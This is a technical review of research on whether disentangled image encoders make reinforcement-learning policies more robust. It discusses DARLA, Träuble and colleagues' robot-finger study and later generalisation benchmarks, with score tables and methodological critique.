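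This combination is new only to the policy, because the encoder's training images included cans and hats against pink walls. The test is also easier than the oranges-and-apples example that motivated it, in which the room colour predicts the reward perfectly. Here every room contains one good type and one bad type, and cakes and balloons keep their values when the room changes. A linear policy on an additive code can therefore fit the training scenes only if it gives the room no weight. It will then treat a can in a pink room correctly, whether or not each factor has its own unit. The policy would still fail if the code had a separate unit for each object-room pair.

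For the other two tests, a Jaco robot arm had to bring its hand to an object. The agent could earn up to 1 point at each of the 150 steps in an episode, depending on how close the hand was. It learned its policy in a simulation that drew a new object colour for each episode and also varied the table's colour and the camera's position and angle.

One test, which stayed in simulation, moved the camera to positions and angles that hardly overlapped with the earlier ones and gave the objects colours that neither the encoder nor the policy had seen. Higgins and colleagues describe this as a test of extrapolation, but the new colours were not far from familiar ones. To choose them, they had cut ten balls out of the space of red, green and blue values, each with a radius of a tenth of the range. The balls take up at most about 4% of the space, so every held-out colour had familiar colours close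 by, unlike the purple background that Cherepanov and colleagues showed to agents trained only on black.

The last test used a real arm. The camera positions and the colours of the table and object came from the same ranges as in training, but the images contained shadows, reflections and light from several sources, which the simulation had not modelled and which were new to both the encoder and the policy. This was the only test in which the lighting changed, and many other things changed at the same time, including the physics, which was slightly different.

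### Scores

Higgins and colleagues trained policies in DeepMind Lab with three algorithms. DQN (deep Q-network) learns to estimate the value of each action from stored past experience. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) trains a policy on fresh experience from several copies of the game running at once. Episodic control has no trained policy network, but keeps a table of past situations and the rewards that followed them, and evaluates a new situation using its nearest neighbours in the table. They used only A3C for the robot arm.

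DARLA's rivals included the plain version of each algorithm and UNREAL, an A3C agent with additional training tasks such as predicting the next reward. Two others used DARLA's procedure with a different frozen encoder, either a β-VAE with a lower β, which learned an entangled code, or a denoising autoencoder. A last variant started with DARLA's own encoder but let the reward change it during policy training. Higgins and colleagues report these average rewards per episode in the changed environments:

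| Agent | Lab, DQN | Lab, A3C | Lab, episodic control | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain algorithm | 1.86 | 5.32 | −0.41 | 97.64 | 94.56 |
| UNREAL | – | 4.13 | – | – | – |
| Entangled β-VAE, frozen | 3.45 | 15.66 | 5.69 | 84.77 | 59.99 |
| Denoising autoencoder, frozen | 7.83 | 6.74 | 5.59 | 85.15 | 100.72 |
| DARLA, encoder not frozen | 13.36 | 1.40 | – | 86.59 | 99.25 |
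| DARLA | 10.25 | 19.70 | 11.41 | 100.85 | 108.20 |

DARLA comes first in four of the five columns. Higgins and colleagues report that it differs from all the baselines at p < 0.01, with each average based on 60 to 150 observations. Their training curves average 20 random seeds, so some observations may come from the same trained agent. If so, the observations aren't independent, and the differences are less certain than the test implies.

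The researchers summarise the gain as a median "270.3% improvement" in one place and a "2.7 times improvement" in another, but both figures describe the same increase. With A3C in DeepMind Lab, DARLA scored 19.7, which is 3.7 times the plain agent's 5.32, or a rise of 270.3%. This is the median of the five comparisons with plain algorithms if the rise from −0.41 to 11.41 counts as a large gain (a percentage of a negative score means little). The gains on the robot arm were much smaller, at 3% in simulation and 14% in reality.

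The plain A3C agent already performed well on the arm, so a disentangled representation had less room to improve it. The agent had trained on a new object colour in every episode, which is the kind of varied data that made Cherepanov and colleagues' agents more robust.

Comparisons with plain agents also mix several causes. DARLA's encoder had seen hats and cans in pink rooms, and the plain agent's had not. Higgins and colleagues cite UNREAL's low score as evidence that extra unsupervised learning does not always help, but UNREAL learned its extra tasks from the same rooms as its policy, so it had never seen a can in a pink room either. The entangled β-VAE is the better comparison because it had the same images as DARLA. DARLA's score is about three times as high as the entangled β-VAE's with DQN, twice as high with episodic control and 26% higher with A3C. It is also 19% higher on the simulated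 arm and 80% higher on the real arm.

The headline figure comes from A3C in DeepMind Lab, where most of the gain is due to using a pre-trained encoder rather than to disentanglement. Giving the plain agent the frozen, entangled encoder raises its score by 10.3 points, and replacing that encoder with DARLA's adds another 4.0. DQN shows the opposite pattern, gaining 1.6 points from the first change and 6.8 from the second. On the robot arm, the entangled encoder did worse than no pre-training.

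### What else the value of β changed

DARLA beat the entangled β-VAE in every column, which is the experiment's best evidence that disentanglement helps. The two encoders differed only in β, which was 175 for DARLA and 1 for the entangled encoder on the arm, and 1 and 0.1 respectively in DeepMind Lab. But β also affects how many units an encoder uses to store information about the image. DARLA's encoder used 8 of its 32 units on the arm and 20 in DeepMind Lab, while the entangled encoder used all 32 in both.

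Higgins and colleagues find DARLA's success surprising because its code holds less information, but a policy can benefit from that. With 8 active units instead of 32, the policy has fewer weights that could end up responding to irrelevant detail, even if each unit mixes several factors. On this account, DARLA's high β helped as a form of regularisation, and the separation of the factors was a by-product.

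Neither entanglement nor the number of active units is enough to explain the entangled β-VAE's collapse. The denoising autoencoder also used all 32 units, and Higgins and colleagues count its code as entangled, but it scored 100.72 on the real arm, compared with 59.99 for the entangled β-VAE. Training on images with missing patches may have made the denoising autoencoder more tolerant of unfamiliar images.

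A low β can also make a code less smooth. In 2018, Burgess and colleagues, several of them from the same team, trained two models on pictures of a blurred spot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The model with β at 150 used two units, and a small step along either one moved the spot a little. The ordinary VAE, with β at 1, spread the two factors over four units. In places its code had breaks, where a tiny change in a unit made the spot jump or produced two spots. Rotating a disentangled code would not create such breaks. The settings in this study were almost the same as those used on the arm. If the arm's entangled encoder had similar breaks, two nearly identical positions of the object could have had very different codes, which would make the task harder for any policy.

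None of the agents in the experiment isolates the effect of how DARLA's code is arranged. The researchers could have done this by multiplying DARLA's codes by a fixed random rotation and training a policy on the result. The rotated code contains exactly the same information and is just as smooth, but each of its units mixes many factors. If this policy had transferred worse than the original, the cause could only have been the loss of separate units.

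DARLA also learned the original task faster than agents with the entangled β-VAE or the denoising autoencoder, and reached a higher final score. The table lists rewards in the changed environment, not the share of original performance retained. If one agent scores only 80% as high as another on the original task and neither loses anything in transfer, the first will still score 20% lower in such a table. Some of DARLA's lead over the other frozen encoders must therefore reflect better learning in general, though the scores do not show how much.

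### The agent whose encoder was not frozen

According to the argument for DARLA, training the encoder on reward should harm it, because reward doesn't train it to represent the room and the object separately. The results with A3C seemed to match this prediction. When the reward could change the encoder, the score in DeepMind Lab fell from 19.7 to 1.4, below the plain agent's score. Scores on the robot arm fell less, from 100.85 to 86.59 in simulation and from 108.2 to 99.25 in reality.

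With DQN, letting the encoder keep training raised the score from 10.25 to 13.36, the best DQN result. This agent was also better at the original task, where DARLA, with its encoder frozen, earned roughly 20% less reward than unfrozen agents. Higgins and colleagues attribute A3C's drop in score to overfitting to the training environment, but they do not explain why DQN avoids this, calling the effect curious and leaving it for future work. One possible reason is that A3C learns only from its current experience, whereas DQN also replays old experience.

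Training time might be another explanation. The DQN curves run to about 5 million steps and the A3C curves to about 16 million, so A3C had longer to alter its encoder. Perhaps DQN's encoder stayed disentangled, in which case starting with a disentangled encoder was enough, without freezing it. Or perhaps it became entangled and still transferred well, which would count against the argument that disentanglement makes policies robust. Measuring the encoder's disentanglement after policy training would have distinguished these two possibilities.

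### What the transfer score measures

To show that the degree of disentanglement mattered, Higgins and colleagues trained encoders with different values of β and gave each a transfer score. They then ran the episodic-control version of DARLA with these encoders in DeepMind Lab. The score correlated with the reward in the pink room (r = 0.6, p < 0.001), so it accounts for about 36% of the variance in reward.

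The researchers treat the transfer score as an approximate measure of disentanglement, but it does not examine single units. They train a linear classifier to identify the room and the object from the code, using only some of the object-room pairs, and the score is its accuracy on the remaining pairs. In their example, the classifier is trained on two of the objects in one room and the other two in the other room, then tested with the rooms swapped. The score therefore already measures transfer to new combinations. A correlation between it and the agent's reward shows that an encoder whose code lets a linear classifier generalize to new pairs also tends to let an agent perform well on them. Träuble and colleagues later found the same kind of link between the performance of small predictors under a shift and that of policies under a similar one.

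The score can also be low for a perfectly separated code, because each room appears with only two of the objects in the training pairs. Suppose the code has one unit for each object, which is 1 if that object is present and 0 otherwise, and a room unit that is +1 or −1. A least-norm linear fit to the four training pairs, without a constant term, gives the correct object in a swapped room a score of 0.6 and each of the two objects paired with that room in training a score of 0.4. The correct object still scores highest, but a little noise in the code could reverse the order.

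Higgins and colleagues illustrate the score with three encoders, at 0.457, 0.196 and 0.065. With the best encoder, changing the room unit altered little in the decoded picture except the background. With the middle one, the type of object also changed, and with the worst, other objects appeared and a hat changed shape. So the score follows visible disentanglement, but even with the best encoder, the classifier got more than half of the new pairs wrong. If an answer counts only when both room and object are right, random guessing would score 0.125. The lowest score is below that, as one would expect if the classifier had learned each training pair as a whole and so misread the new ones.

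The score also depends on what information the encoder keeps. If an encoder has dropped the objects, as the pixel-based β-VAE did, a classifier can't identify them and an agent can't tell a can from a hat, so both the score and the reward will be low however the remaining information is arranged. Higgins and colleagues produced their range of encoders by varying β, so some of the correlation between score and reward could be due to this loss of information.

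The correlation also cannot be evidence for giving each factor its own unit. A linear classifier trained by plain gradient descent from zero weights performs the same when the code is rotated, and Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures disentanglement only "up to linearity". Episodic control is also unaffected by rotation, because it looks up the nearest stored codes, and rotation doesn't change ordinary straight-line distances. It benefits from a code that places a can in a pink room closer to a can in a green room than to a cake in a pink room. If a disentangled code has this property, every rotation of it does too.

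## A study of 240 encoders and 11,520 policies

DARLA's disentangled encoder beat its entangled one in every test, but the two also differed in other ways, and Higgins and colleagues never measured how closely single units matched single factors. Träuble and colleagues measured this in 240 encoders and trained at least 40 policies on each. More disentangled encoders gave slightly more robust policies in some tests, but the advantage disappeared among equally informative encoders.

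The researchers had hoped for a different result. Dittadi, one of the study's two lead authors, explains in the doctoral thesis *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2022) that the team created its images of the robot finger partly to test disentangled codes on realistic tasks such as controlling a robot. When the results on disentanglement were mostly negative, the team widened the study to other properties of the encoders.

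### The encoders and the policies

The images have seven factors: the angles of the finger's three joints, and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. Every encoder has ten latent units, enough for each factor to have its own.

Half of the encoders are standard β-VAEs. The other half are Ada-GVAEs, a variant trained on pairs of images that differ in a single factor. An Ada-GVAE encodes both images, treats the units that differ least between them as unchanged, and replaces the values of those units in both codes with their average before decoding. The training data doesn't label which factor changed, but the model can reconstruct both images well only if the remaining units capture the whole change.

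For each type of encoder, the researchers set β to 1, 2 or 4, applied the penalty in full from the start or phased it in over 50,000 steps, and trained with or without random noise added to the input images. They repeated each of these 12 combinations with ten random seeds, making 120 encoders of each type.

Training on image pairs produced the disentanglement. Dittadi reports that almost all of the encoders trained without pairs had lower DCI and MIG scores than any encoder trained with them. In the larger collection of Dittadi and colleagues, 29% of the encoders trained with pairs had DCI scores above 0.99, so the study includes codes that are almost perfectly disentangled. But comparing more and less disentangled encoders also largely means comparing two training methods.

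With the encoders frozen, Träuble and colleagues trained policies using soft actor-critic, an algorithm that seeks high reward while keeping the policy's actions as varied as possible. In the reaching task, the cube is fixed at a random position and the finger has two seconds to touch it. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = -750\,\big[d(g_t, e_t) - d(g_{t-1}, e_{t-1})\big],$$

where $e_t$ is the position of the fingertip, $g_t$ that of the cube, and $d$ the distance between them. Moving one centimetre closer earns 7.5. Success is 0 if the fingertip ends no closer than it began and 1 if it touches the centre of one of the cube's faces. In the pushing task, the finger has four seconds to move the cube to a goal position, and success is the share of the cube's volume that overlaps with the goal. At about 80% the task looks solved.

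The researchers trained 20 reaching policies on each encoder, 4,800 in all. The pushing task takes about ten times as much computation, so they used only 96 encoders for it, with ten policies each. They then trained all 5,760 policies again with an L1 penalty on the first layer of each policy network, for a total of 11,520. Training and testing the policies took about 87 years of processor time.

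The cube comes in twelve evenly spaced hues. The encoders were trained on eight of them and the policies on four of those eight, with one of the four chosen at random for each episode. Of the four hues new to the encoders (orange, yellow, yellow-green and blue), yellow is the furthest from the training hues because its neighbours, orange and yellow-green, are also new, whereas blue lies between two training hues. Each test in simulation averages 200 episodes.

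### Disentanglement and reward

With the training colours, reaching policies succeeded almost every time, whichever encoder they used. Pushing policies varied more, though nearly all learned the task. The researchers then calculated rank correlations between properties of the encoders and the reward that policies earned in each test. A rank correlation is 1 if ranking the encoders by a property gives the same order as ranking them by their policies' reward.

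Disentanglement made no difference for colours new to the encoder. The correlations of DCI and MIG with reward lie between −0.03 and 0.09 in both tasks, with and without the L1 penalty.

For colours new to the policy only, the correlations are weak but mostly positive. The table gives the values from Dittadi, before and after an adjustment for informativeness:

| Policies | DCI | DCI, adjusted | MIG | MIG, adjusted |
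|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Reaching, L1 penalty | 0.13 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| Pushing | 0.04 | −0.16 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Pushing, L1 penalty | 0.22 | −0.15 | 0.22 | −0.16 |

If each encoder counts as one observation, a correlation has to exceed about 0.13 in reaching and 0.20 in pushing to be significant at the 5% level. Some of the unadjusted correlations exceed these thresholds, but none of the adjusted ones do.

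Two other disentanglement scores, SAP and modularity, gave mixed results. In reaching without the penalty, SAP's correlation with reward fell from 0.24 to 0.09 after the adjustment, much as MIG's did. Modularity's correlation was negative and hardly changed, going from −0.30 to −0.28. These figures are weak evidence, because Dittadi and colleagues had already found that neither score captures disentanglement well on these images.

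### How the adjustment works

Because more disentangled encoders also tend to be more informative, Träuble and colleagues compared encoders that were equally informative. Exact matches are rare, so they used a method from *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019), which estimates what a typical encoder of the same informativeness would achieve:

1. For each encoder, train small neural networks to predict the seven factors from the code, using 10,000 labelled images. Their accuracy is the measure of informativeness.
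2. Find the five encoders whose accuracy is closest.
3. Average the results of the policies trained on those five. This is the result to expect from the encoder's informativeness alone.
4. Subtract that average from the encoder's own result, which leaves a residual.
5. Correlate the residuals with the disentanglement scores.

In symbols, if $R_i$ is the result for encoder $i$ and $N(i)$ its five neighbours, the residual is

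$$\tilde{R}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \in N(i)} R_j.$$

Suppose the policies on one encoder earn 62 and those on its neighbours earn 60 on average. The residual is +2, so this encoder does slightly better than expected from its informativeness. If disentanglement helped beyond making encoders more informative, the more disentangled encoders would tend to have positive residuals.

The method somewhat understates correlations. It subtracts an average of only five results, which is noisy, and this can shrink a correlation by about a tenth even when informativeness has no effect on reward. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* adjusted both the disentanglement scores and the outcome, whereas Träuble and colleagues describe adjusting only the outcome. If MIG and informativeness had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting both would raise the remaining correlation of 0.10 for reaching to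 about 0.14. A small benefit is therefore possible in that case, but it is hard to argue for one in the other three, where the adjusted correlations are negative.

The adjustment doesn't erase every correlation. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* examined whether a classifier's predictions change with a factor that should be irrelevant. More disentangled codes gave fairer predictions on most of the seven datasets, even among codes of similar accuracy.

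### Was it right to adjust?

Adjusting for informativeness makes sense if something else causes both informativeness and disentanglement. But if disentanglement makes the factors easier to read, and that in turn helps the policy, the adjustment is misleading because it removes a real benefit. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* includes a causal diagram of this second kind, in which disentanglement influences both accuracy and fairness.

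There is some evidence that informativeness and disentanglement have a common cause. Dittadi reports that when an encoder trained with pairs failed to disentangle the factors fully, it was usually because too strong a penalty had made it drop the cube's rotation, the factor that changes the fewest pixels, which lowered both measures. But this doesn't rule out that disentanglement also makes the factors easier to read.

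Even if it does, the adjustment would hide only the advantage of a code that is easier to read in general, because it uses accuracy on familiar images. It would not hide an advantage that appears only when the colour changes, which is the kind disentanglement is supposed to provide.

The same distinction matters for how fast policies learn. After 20,000 of the 400,000 training steps in reaching, the correlation between DCI and reward on the training colours was 0.40, or 0.54 with the L1 penalty. After adjusting for informativeness, these correlations were −0.12 and 0.08. DARLA also learned its original task faster than agents with entangled encoders, possibly because its representation was easier to read.

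The results at the end of training are less consistent. On the training colours, the adjusted correlation of DCI with reward was 0.19 without the L1 penalty and −0.27 with it. Informativeness still correlated with the residuals, at 0.17 and −0.15 respectively, so the adjustment had not fully worked in either case. Because the correlation between DCI and reward changes sign when a small penalty is added to the policy, it is weak evidence for or against disentanglement.

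### Policies that prefer few inputs

Träuble and colleagues added the L1 penalty so that policies could benefit from having one factor per unit. They increased its strength gradually during training.

The penalty made policies more robust to both kinds of new colour, especially colours new only to the policy. On the training colours, it barely lowered reward in reaching but lowered it significantly in pushing. Policies with disentangled encoders didn't benefit more than the others, and all the adjusted correlations in the table are negative when the penalty is used.

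This counts against the sparsity argument, but sparsity should not have mattered much in this test. Ng's comparison showed a large advantage for L1 with hundreds of irrelevant inputs. A reaching policy here has 16 inputs: ten latent units, three joint angles and three joint velocities. In a disentangled code, colour is the only factor the policy needs to ignore, apart from the joint angles, which it receives twice. Colour also varied throughout training without predicting where the cube was, so training would tend to reduce the policy's reliance on colour even without the penalty. The penalty may have helped simply by shrinking any remaining weight on colour.

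### A better predictor of robustness

Some properties of the encoders did predict reward. On colours that the encoder had seen in training but the policy had not, reward in reaching rose with the accuracy of the small factor predictors (correlation 0.32) and fell with the encoder's reconstruction error (−0.41). Neither measure was a useful predictor on colours new to the encoder, where the correlations were −0.17 and 0.02. Reward on the training colours did not predict reward on these new colours either.

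The best predictor was what Träuble and colleagues call a generalisation score. For each factor, they train a small network to read it from the code, using only images with the policy's four training colours. They test these networks on images with other colours and average the errors over all factors except colour. The score is the negative of this average, so higher is better. Training a policy to reach the cube takes about 1,000 times as much computation as calculating the score.

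The next table, also with values from Dittadi, shows how well the score predicted reward. Each column's score was calculated with the same kind of colour change as the policy's test.

| Policies | New to the policy only | Adjusted | New to the encoder | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Reaching, L1 penalty | 0.48 | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Pushing | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
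| Pushing, L1 penalty | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The score remains a strong predictor after the adjustment in all four cases when the colours are new to the encoder. When the colours are new only to the policy and the policy has an L1 penalty, the score adds no predictive power beyond ordinary informativeness.

Most of the score's predictive power comes from measuring errors in the cube's position. In reaching without the penalty, the part of the score for errors in either of the cube's position coordinates had a correlation of 0.84 with reward on colours new to the encoder. The parts for the three joint angles had correlations of 0.33, 0.28 and 0.02, which makes sense because the policy receives those angles directly.

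It is unsurprising that the score has predictive value, because a policy is unlikely to find a yellow cube in the code when a small network no longer can. Researchers can use the score to test encoders with little compute before training any policies. The result also suggests that an encoder has to represent the cube's position correctly even when the colour changes, and that it can do this with either a disentangled or an entangled code.

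Training the encoder on noisy images helped it identify an object's other factors when the colour was unfamiliar. In Dittadi's example, a perfectly disentangled encoder trained without noise often got a cube's rotation wrong when the cube's colour was not in its training data, especially when the cube was yellow. An equally disentangled encoder trained with noise identified the other factors relatively well. Both models reconstructed the cube in a colour from their training data.

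So the encoder's mistakes affected units other than the colour unit. An aligned code would have an advantage only if the mistakes were confined to that unit. Dittadi reports that encoders at every level of disentanglement encoded new colours unreliably.

Noise may also account for part of the generalisation score's correlation of 0.80. Half of the encoders trained with noise, which improved both their scores and their policies. If the correlation partly reflects this difference between the two halves, the score would be less useful for choosing among encoders that all trained with noise.

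### A sphere and a real robot

The encoders had never seen any object but a cube. Träuble and colleagues replaced it with a sphere and tested 960 of the reaching policies without further training:

| Colour of the sphere | Policies that came within 5 cm on average | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Used in policy training | All | About 95% |
| New to the policy only | More than 98.5% | – |
| New to the encoder | Almost 70% | Above 80% |

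A new shape reduced performance only a little, probably because reaching depends mainly on where the object is. An encoder that represents the sphere as a cube in the same place still provides most of the information the policy needs. Performance dropped more with colours the encoder wasn't trained on.

The researchers also ran policies on the real robot, having trained them without real images and without deliberately varying the simulation to prepare them for the change. They first tested 960 reaching policies, from 96 encoders, on a red cube in two positions, and many did well. The best predictors of performance on the robot were the generalisation score calculated on labelled photographs of the real robot and the policy's reward in simulation on colours new to the encoder. Encoders trained with noise again did better. The researchers do not list disentanglement among the good predictors.

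The researchers then chose 50 policies with high generalisation scores on the photographs and tested them on green and blue cubes in four positions. About 80% brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube, and many could also reach a green sphere. Because the researchers had used photographs to select these policies, a typical policy trained in simulation might do worse.

For the pushing task, the researchers selected policies in the same way and used only encoders trained with noise. Some of these policies pushed the real cube to its goal, but they present example episodes without reporting a success rate.

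### What the design leaves open

Träuble and colleagues compared encoders that differed in disentanglement mostly because of how they were trained, without holding everything else fixed. If training on pairs had a harmful side effect, it could have cancelled out a benefit of disentanglement. Rotating the disentangled codes would have avoided this problem, both here and in the DARLA experiment.

Reaching also left little room for improvement. When nearly every policy succeeds, small random differences can determine the ranking and hide a real effect. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the generalisation score correlated with the same rewards at 0.61. Pushing left more room for improvement but showed no clearer benefit from disentanglement, although 96 encoders may have been too few to detect a small one.

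The policies received the joint angles separately, which made entanglement less harmful. If one unit of the code held the sum of the cube's position and a joint angle, these policies could subtract the known angle to recover the position. A policy with only the code would need another unit to separate the two. A robot that had to infer its joint angles from the image might therefore gain more from a disentangled code.

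Perhaps the study's most important limitation is that cube colour never predicted anything during training, and each training colour appeared with cubes in random positions. The study therefore tests whether policies can tolerate new values of a factor they had reason to ignore. It does not test new combinations of familiar values, or misleading correlations like the one in the example of the oranges and apples, where room colour predicts reward during training and the test breaks that link.

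The study covers only autoencoders and one learning algorithm, soft actor-critic. Träuble and colleagues expect similar results with other algorithms, because PPO and another standard method perform much like soft actor-critic when they learn pushing from the true factors. But that comparison tests how well the algorithms learn the task, so it is only weak evidence about how well their policies handle new colours.

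### Why DARLA's results can still be right

Higgins and colleagues reported that disentanglement predicts transfer, which seems to contradict this study, but their evidence was the transfer score. That score is computed by training a small predictor on some object-room pairs and testing it on others, so it is closer to a generalisation score than to DCI or MIG.

In both studies, an encoder that let a small predictor cope with a change tended to let a policy cope with a similar change. Träuble and colleagues also calculated standard disentanglement scores, which predicted the policies' robustness much less well. Higgins and colleagues didn't calculate MIG, so we can't tell from their data whether DARLA's correlation would have looked the same with it.

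In the direct comparison, DARLA beat an agent with an entangled β-VAE, but DARLA's β was also up to 175 times as high. Träuble and colleagues varied β only from 1 to 4 and gave every encoder ten units. Because their disentanglement came from image pairs, they could compare very different levels of it without changing β much.

Because the study used a narrow range of β, it doesn't show how a very strong penalty affects a policy, and so doesn't refute DARLA's result. But the narrow range helps separate disentanglement from the other effects of a high β, such as fewer active units or a smoother code. When disentanglement varied without a very strong penalty, its benefit was small or absent, which makes it more likely that DARLA gained from those other effects. The evidence is indirect, since only DARLA's game tested new combinations, not the robot-finger task.

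Locatello and colleagues raised the same doubt in 2018. They listed DARLA among several successful uses of disentanglement methods, but wrote that it was unclear whether disentanglement explained their success. They also suspected that some disentanglement scores partly measure informativeness.

Nobody appears to have replicated the study or published a rebuttal. Later work on other kinds of pretrained encoder supports its warning that good performance in familiar conditions is a poor guide to robustness. *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (2023) compared 15 pretrained vision models on ten simulated manipulation tasks with changes in lighting, texture and surrounding objects. Among vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, the best predictor of robustness was how well a model separates objects from their surroundings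 without having been trained to do so. This ability predicted how the models ranked in robustness better than their accuracy in the original environment did.

Träuble and colleagues did not compare their agents with ones trained end to end, so their results also leave open whether a frozen, pretrained encoder works better than one trained with the policy. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) made that comparison for agents that learn a model of their environment. Under visual changes, even agents with autoencoders pretrained on images from the task itself did worse than agents that learned their encoders from scratch.

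## Tests of disentangled encoders without a policy

When a policy fails on a new colour, the encoder may have represented the scene incorrectly, or the policy may have responded badly to a correct representation. Testing the encoder without a policy separates these two causes. Researchers change the images and check whether a small predictor can still recover the factors, such as a cube's position, from the encoder's output. If that output gives the wrong position, every policy that relies on it receives the same error.

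### Reading the other factors after a colour change

In 2020, Dittadi and colleagues tested their 1,080 encoders this way. They trained one predictor per factor on 10,000 images that showed only some of the cube colours, then tested the predictors on images with other colours. They rescaled each factor to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the absolute errors over every factor except colour. The cube's positions span 22 cm, so an error of 0.05 in one of its coordinates is 1.1 cm.

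In the first tests, the encoders had already seen the test colours during training, but the predictors had not. In one split, the predictors were trained on red cubes and tested on seven other colours. A second split used the four highest hues for training and the four lowest for testing, and a third alternated training and test hues. In all three splits, predictors made smaller errors on more disentangled codes.

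The correlation with disentanglement was strong for boosted decision trees but mild for neural networks with two hidden layers, which seemed to benefit only when disentanglement was very high. A policy is a neural network, so the milder result is more relevant to control. It also fits the weak correlations later found in the policies trained on these images. Dittadi and colleagues didn't adjust for informativeness in this test, so even the mild correlation may be partly due to some encoders keeping more information.

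When the colours were new to the encoder as well, the correlation with disentanglement weakened. On 1,809 photographs of the real robot, it was minor at best. Adding noise to the encoder's training images helped much more, clearly reducing errors on unseen colours and on photographs. The noise made no difference when the colours were new only to the predictors, because the encoder then saw only familiar images.

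This noise combined fine grain on each pixel with smooth grey patches, which the researchers designed to imitate the complex lighting in the photographs. It was therefore image augmentation aimed at one of the changes in the test. With this noise, the average error in the real cube's position was below 5% of the range on each axis, although the encoder had trained only on simulated images.

### New values and new combinations

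In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested a much wider range of methods. They trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches, including disentangling autoencoders, networks trained directly on factor labels, and networks pretrained on large collections of photographs. Every model had to predict the factor values of an image. For the autoencoders, a small network learned to predict these values from the frozen encoder's output.

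Each model trained on about 30% of a dataset, and the researchers chose that share in four ways. In 3D Shapes, for example:

- **Random:** Training images came from the whole dataset, as a baseline.
- **Interpolation:** The researchers removed values from inside each range, such as the third and eighth of the ten wall colours.
- **Extrapolation:** They removed values at the end of each range, such as the last two wall colours and the two largest object sizes.
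- **New combinations:** Every value occurred in training, but each training image had the first value of at least one of four factors (floor colour, wall colour, object colour and camera angle). No test image had any of these first values.

The table gives $R^2$ scores, where always guessing the average would score 0. MPI3D consists of photographs of objects on a robot arm, and its factors include the arm's position along two axes. The ResNet-50 in the last row is a standard image network that the researchers pretrained on photographs and then fine-tuned.

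| Dataset and model | Random | New combinations | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes, β-VAE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 3D Shapes, Ada-GVAE | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| 3D Shapes, convolutional network trained on labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| MPI3D, β-VAE | 0.79 | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| MPI3D, Ada-GVAE | 0.65 | −0.03 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| MPI3D, convolutional network trained on labels | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
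| MPI3D, pretrained ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The disentangling autoencoders did no better than ordinary networks trained on labels, and on MPI3D they did worse. Some of that gap comes from lost information, since their codes were already less accurate on familiar images, but that can't explain a drop from 0.79 to −0.06. Photographic detail wasn't the main cause either, because scores on computer-generated versions of the MPI3D images were similar.

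These averages include the factor whose value is new. Schott and colleagues also tested images in which only one factor had an unseen value, and scored the other factors separately. Models, including those trained without a disentangling objective, predicted the unseen value poorly but predicted the other factors almost as well as in the random split, though less consistently. Robustness to a new wall colour requires this accuracy on the other factors, because a robot can get the wall colour wrong as long as it locates the object.

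Results were less favourable on Dittadi and colleagues' robot images, where an encoder trained without noise often got the rotation of a yellow cube wrong. How far errors spread also depends on which factor has a value not seen in training. In MPI3D, an unseen camera height caused widespread errors because it shifts everything else in the picture.

Models made similar mistakes on unseen values. For a factor with true value $y$, prediction $f(x)$ and training average $\bar{y}$, Schott and colleagues calculated

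$$r = \frac{|f(x) - \bar{y}|}{|y - \bar{y}|}.$$

Most values of $r$ were below 1, so predictions were usually closer to the training average than the true values were. Suppose an object's size averages 0.35 in training and is 0.9 in a test image. A prediction of 0.6 gives $r = 0.25/0.55$, or about 0.45. The policy's input would then represent an unusually large object as a fairly large one.

This tendency could protect a policy when the factor is irrelevant to the task. In the earlier fruit example, a leftover weight of 0.1 on the room unit caused a failure only when an extreme colour pushed that unit to −12. If latent units behave like these predictions, the unit would stay near its usual range even with such a colour. But the same tendency harms a policy when the task depends on the factor. For example, a robot arm would stop short when reaching for an object farther away than any in training.

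Across the autoencoders, disentanglement (DCI) correlated with accuracy on the test images at 0.63. Schott and colleagues calculated DCI on the codes of training and test images together, so an encoder that scrambles the test images will get both a lower DCI score and a lower accuracy. This accounts for some of the correlation and weakens it as evidence for disentanglement. When they gave the small prediction network the true factors instead of a learned code, it scored at least 0.996 on every split, including extrapolation, so the prediction network did not limit the autoencoders' accuracy.

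Augmenting the images with random erased patches, noise, blur and small distortions did not significantly improve a convolutional network's extrapolation here, on average. This doesn't contradict Dittadi and colleagues' result with noise, because they left the changed factor out of their score. Noise can make how an encoder represents a cube's position less sensitive to colour without helping it identify a colour it hasn't seen.

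Sometimes the new images vary in a factor that was constant in training. *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024) moved disentangled encoders from one set of simple images to another. Factors that both sets shared usually remained readable, apart from orientation, but colour was harder to read when it was new in the second set. Fine-tuning made colour considerably easier to read from the whole code, but helped less when the predictor had only a pruned version. This suggests that the information about colour was spread over several units, as one would expect when nothing in training led the encoder to reserve one for it.

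### Why some combinations are harder than others

The β-VAE scored 1.00 on new combinations of factors in 3D Shapes but −0.06 in MPI3D. Two studies from the University of Bristol suggest that the difference comes from how the factors combine in the image.

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained autoencoders on 3D Shapes and dSprites, a dataset of white shapes on a black background. They then had the models redraw images with new combinations of factors. In the easiest test on dSprites, they divided the range of each of five factors into three parts, which gives 243 blocks of combinations, and left a single block out of training. In a harder test, they left out every square on the right side of the image, but the models still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

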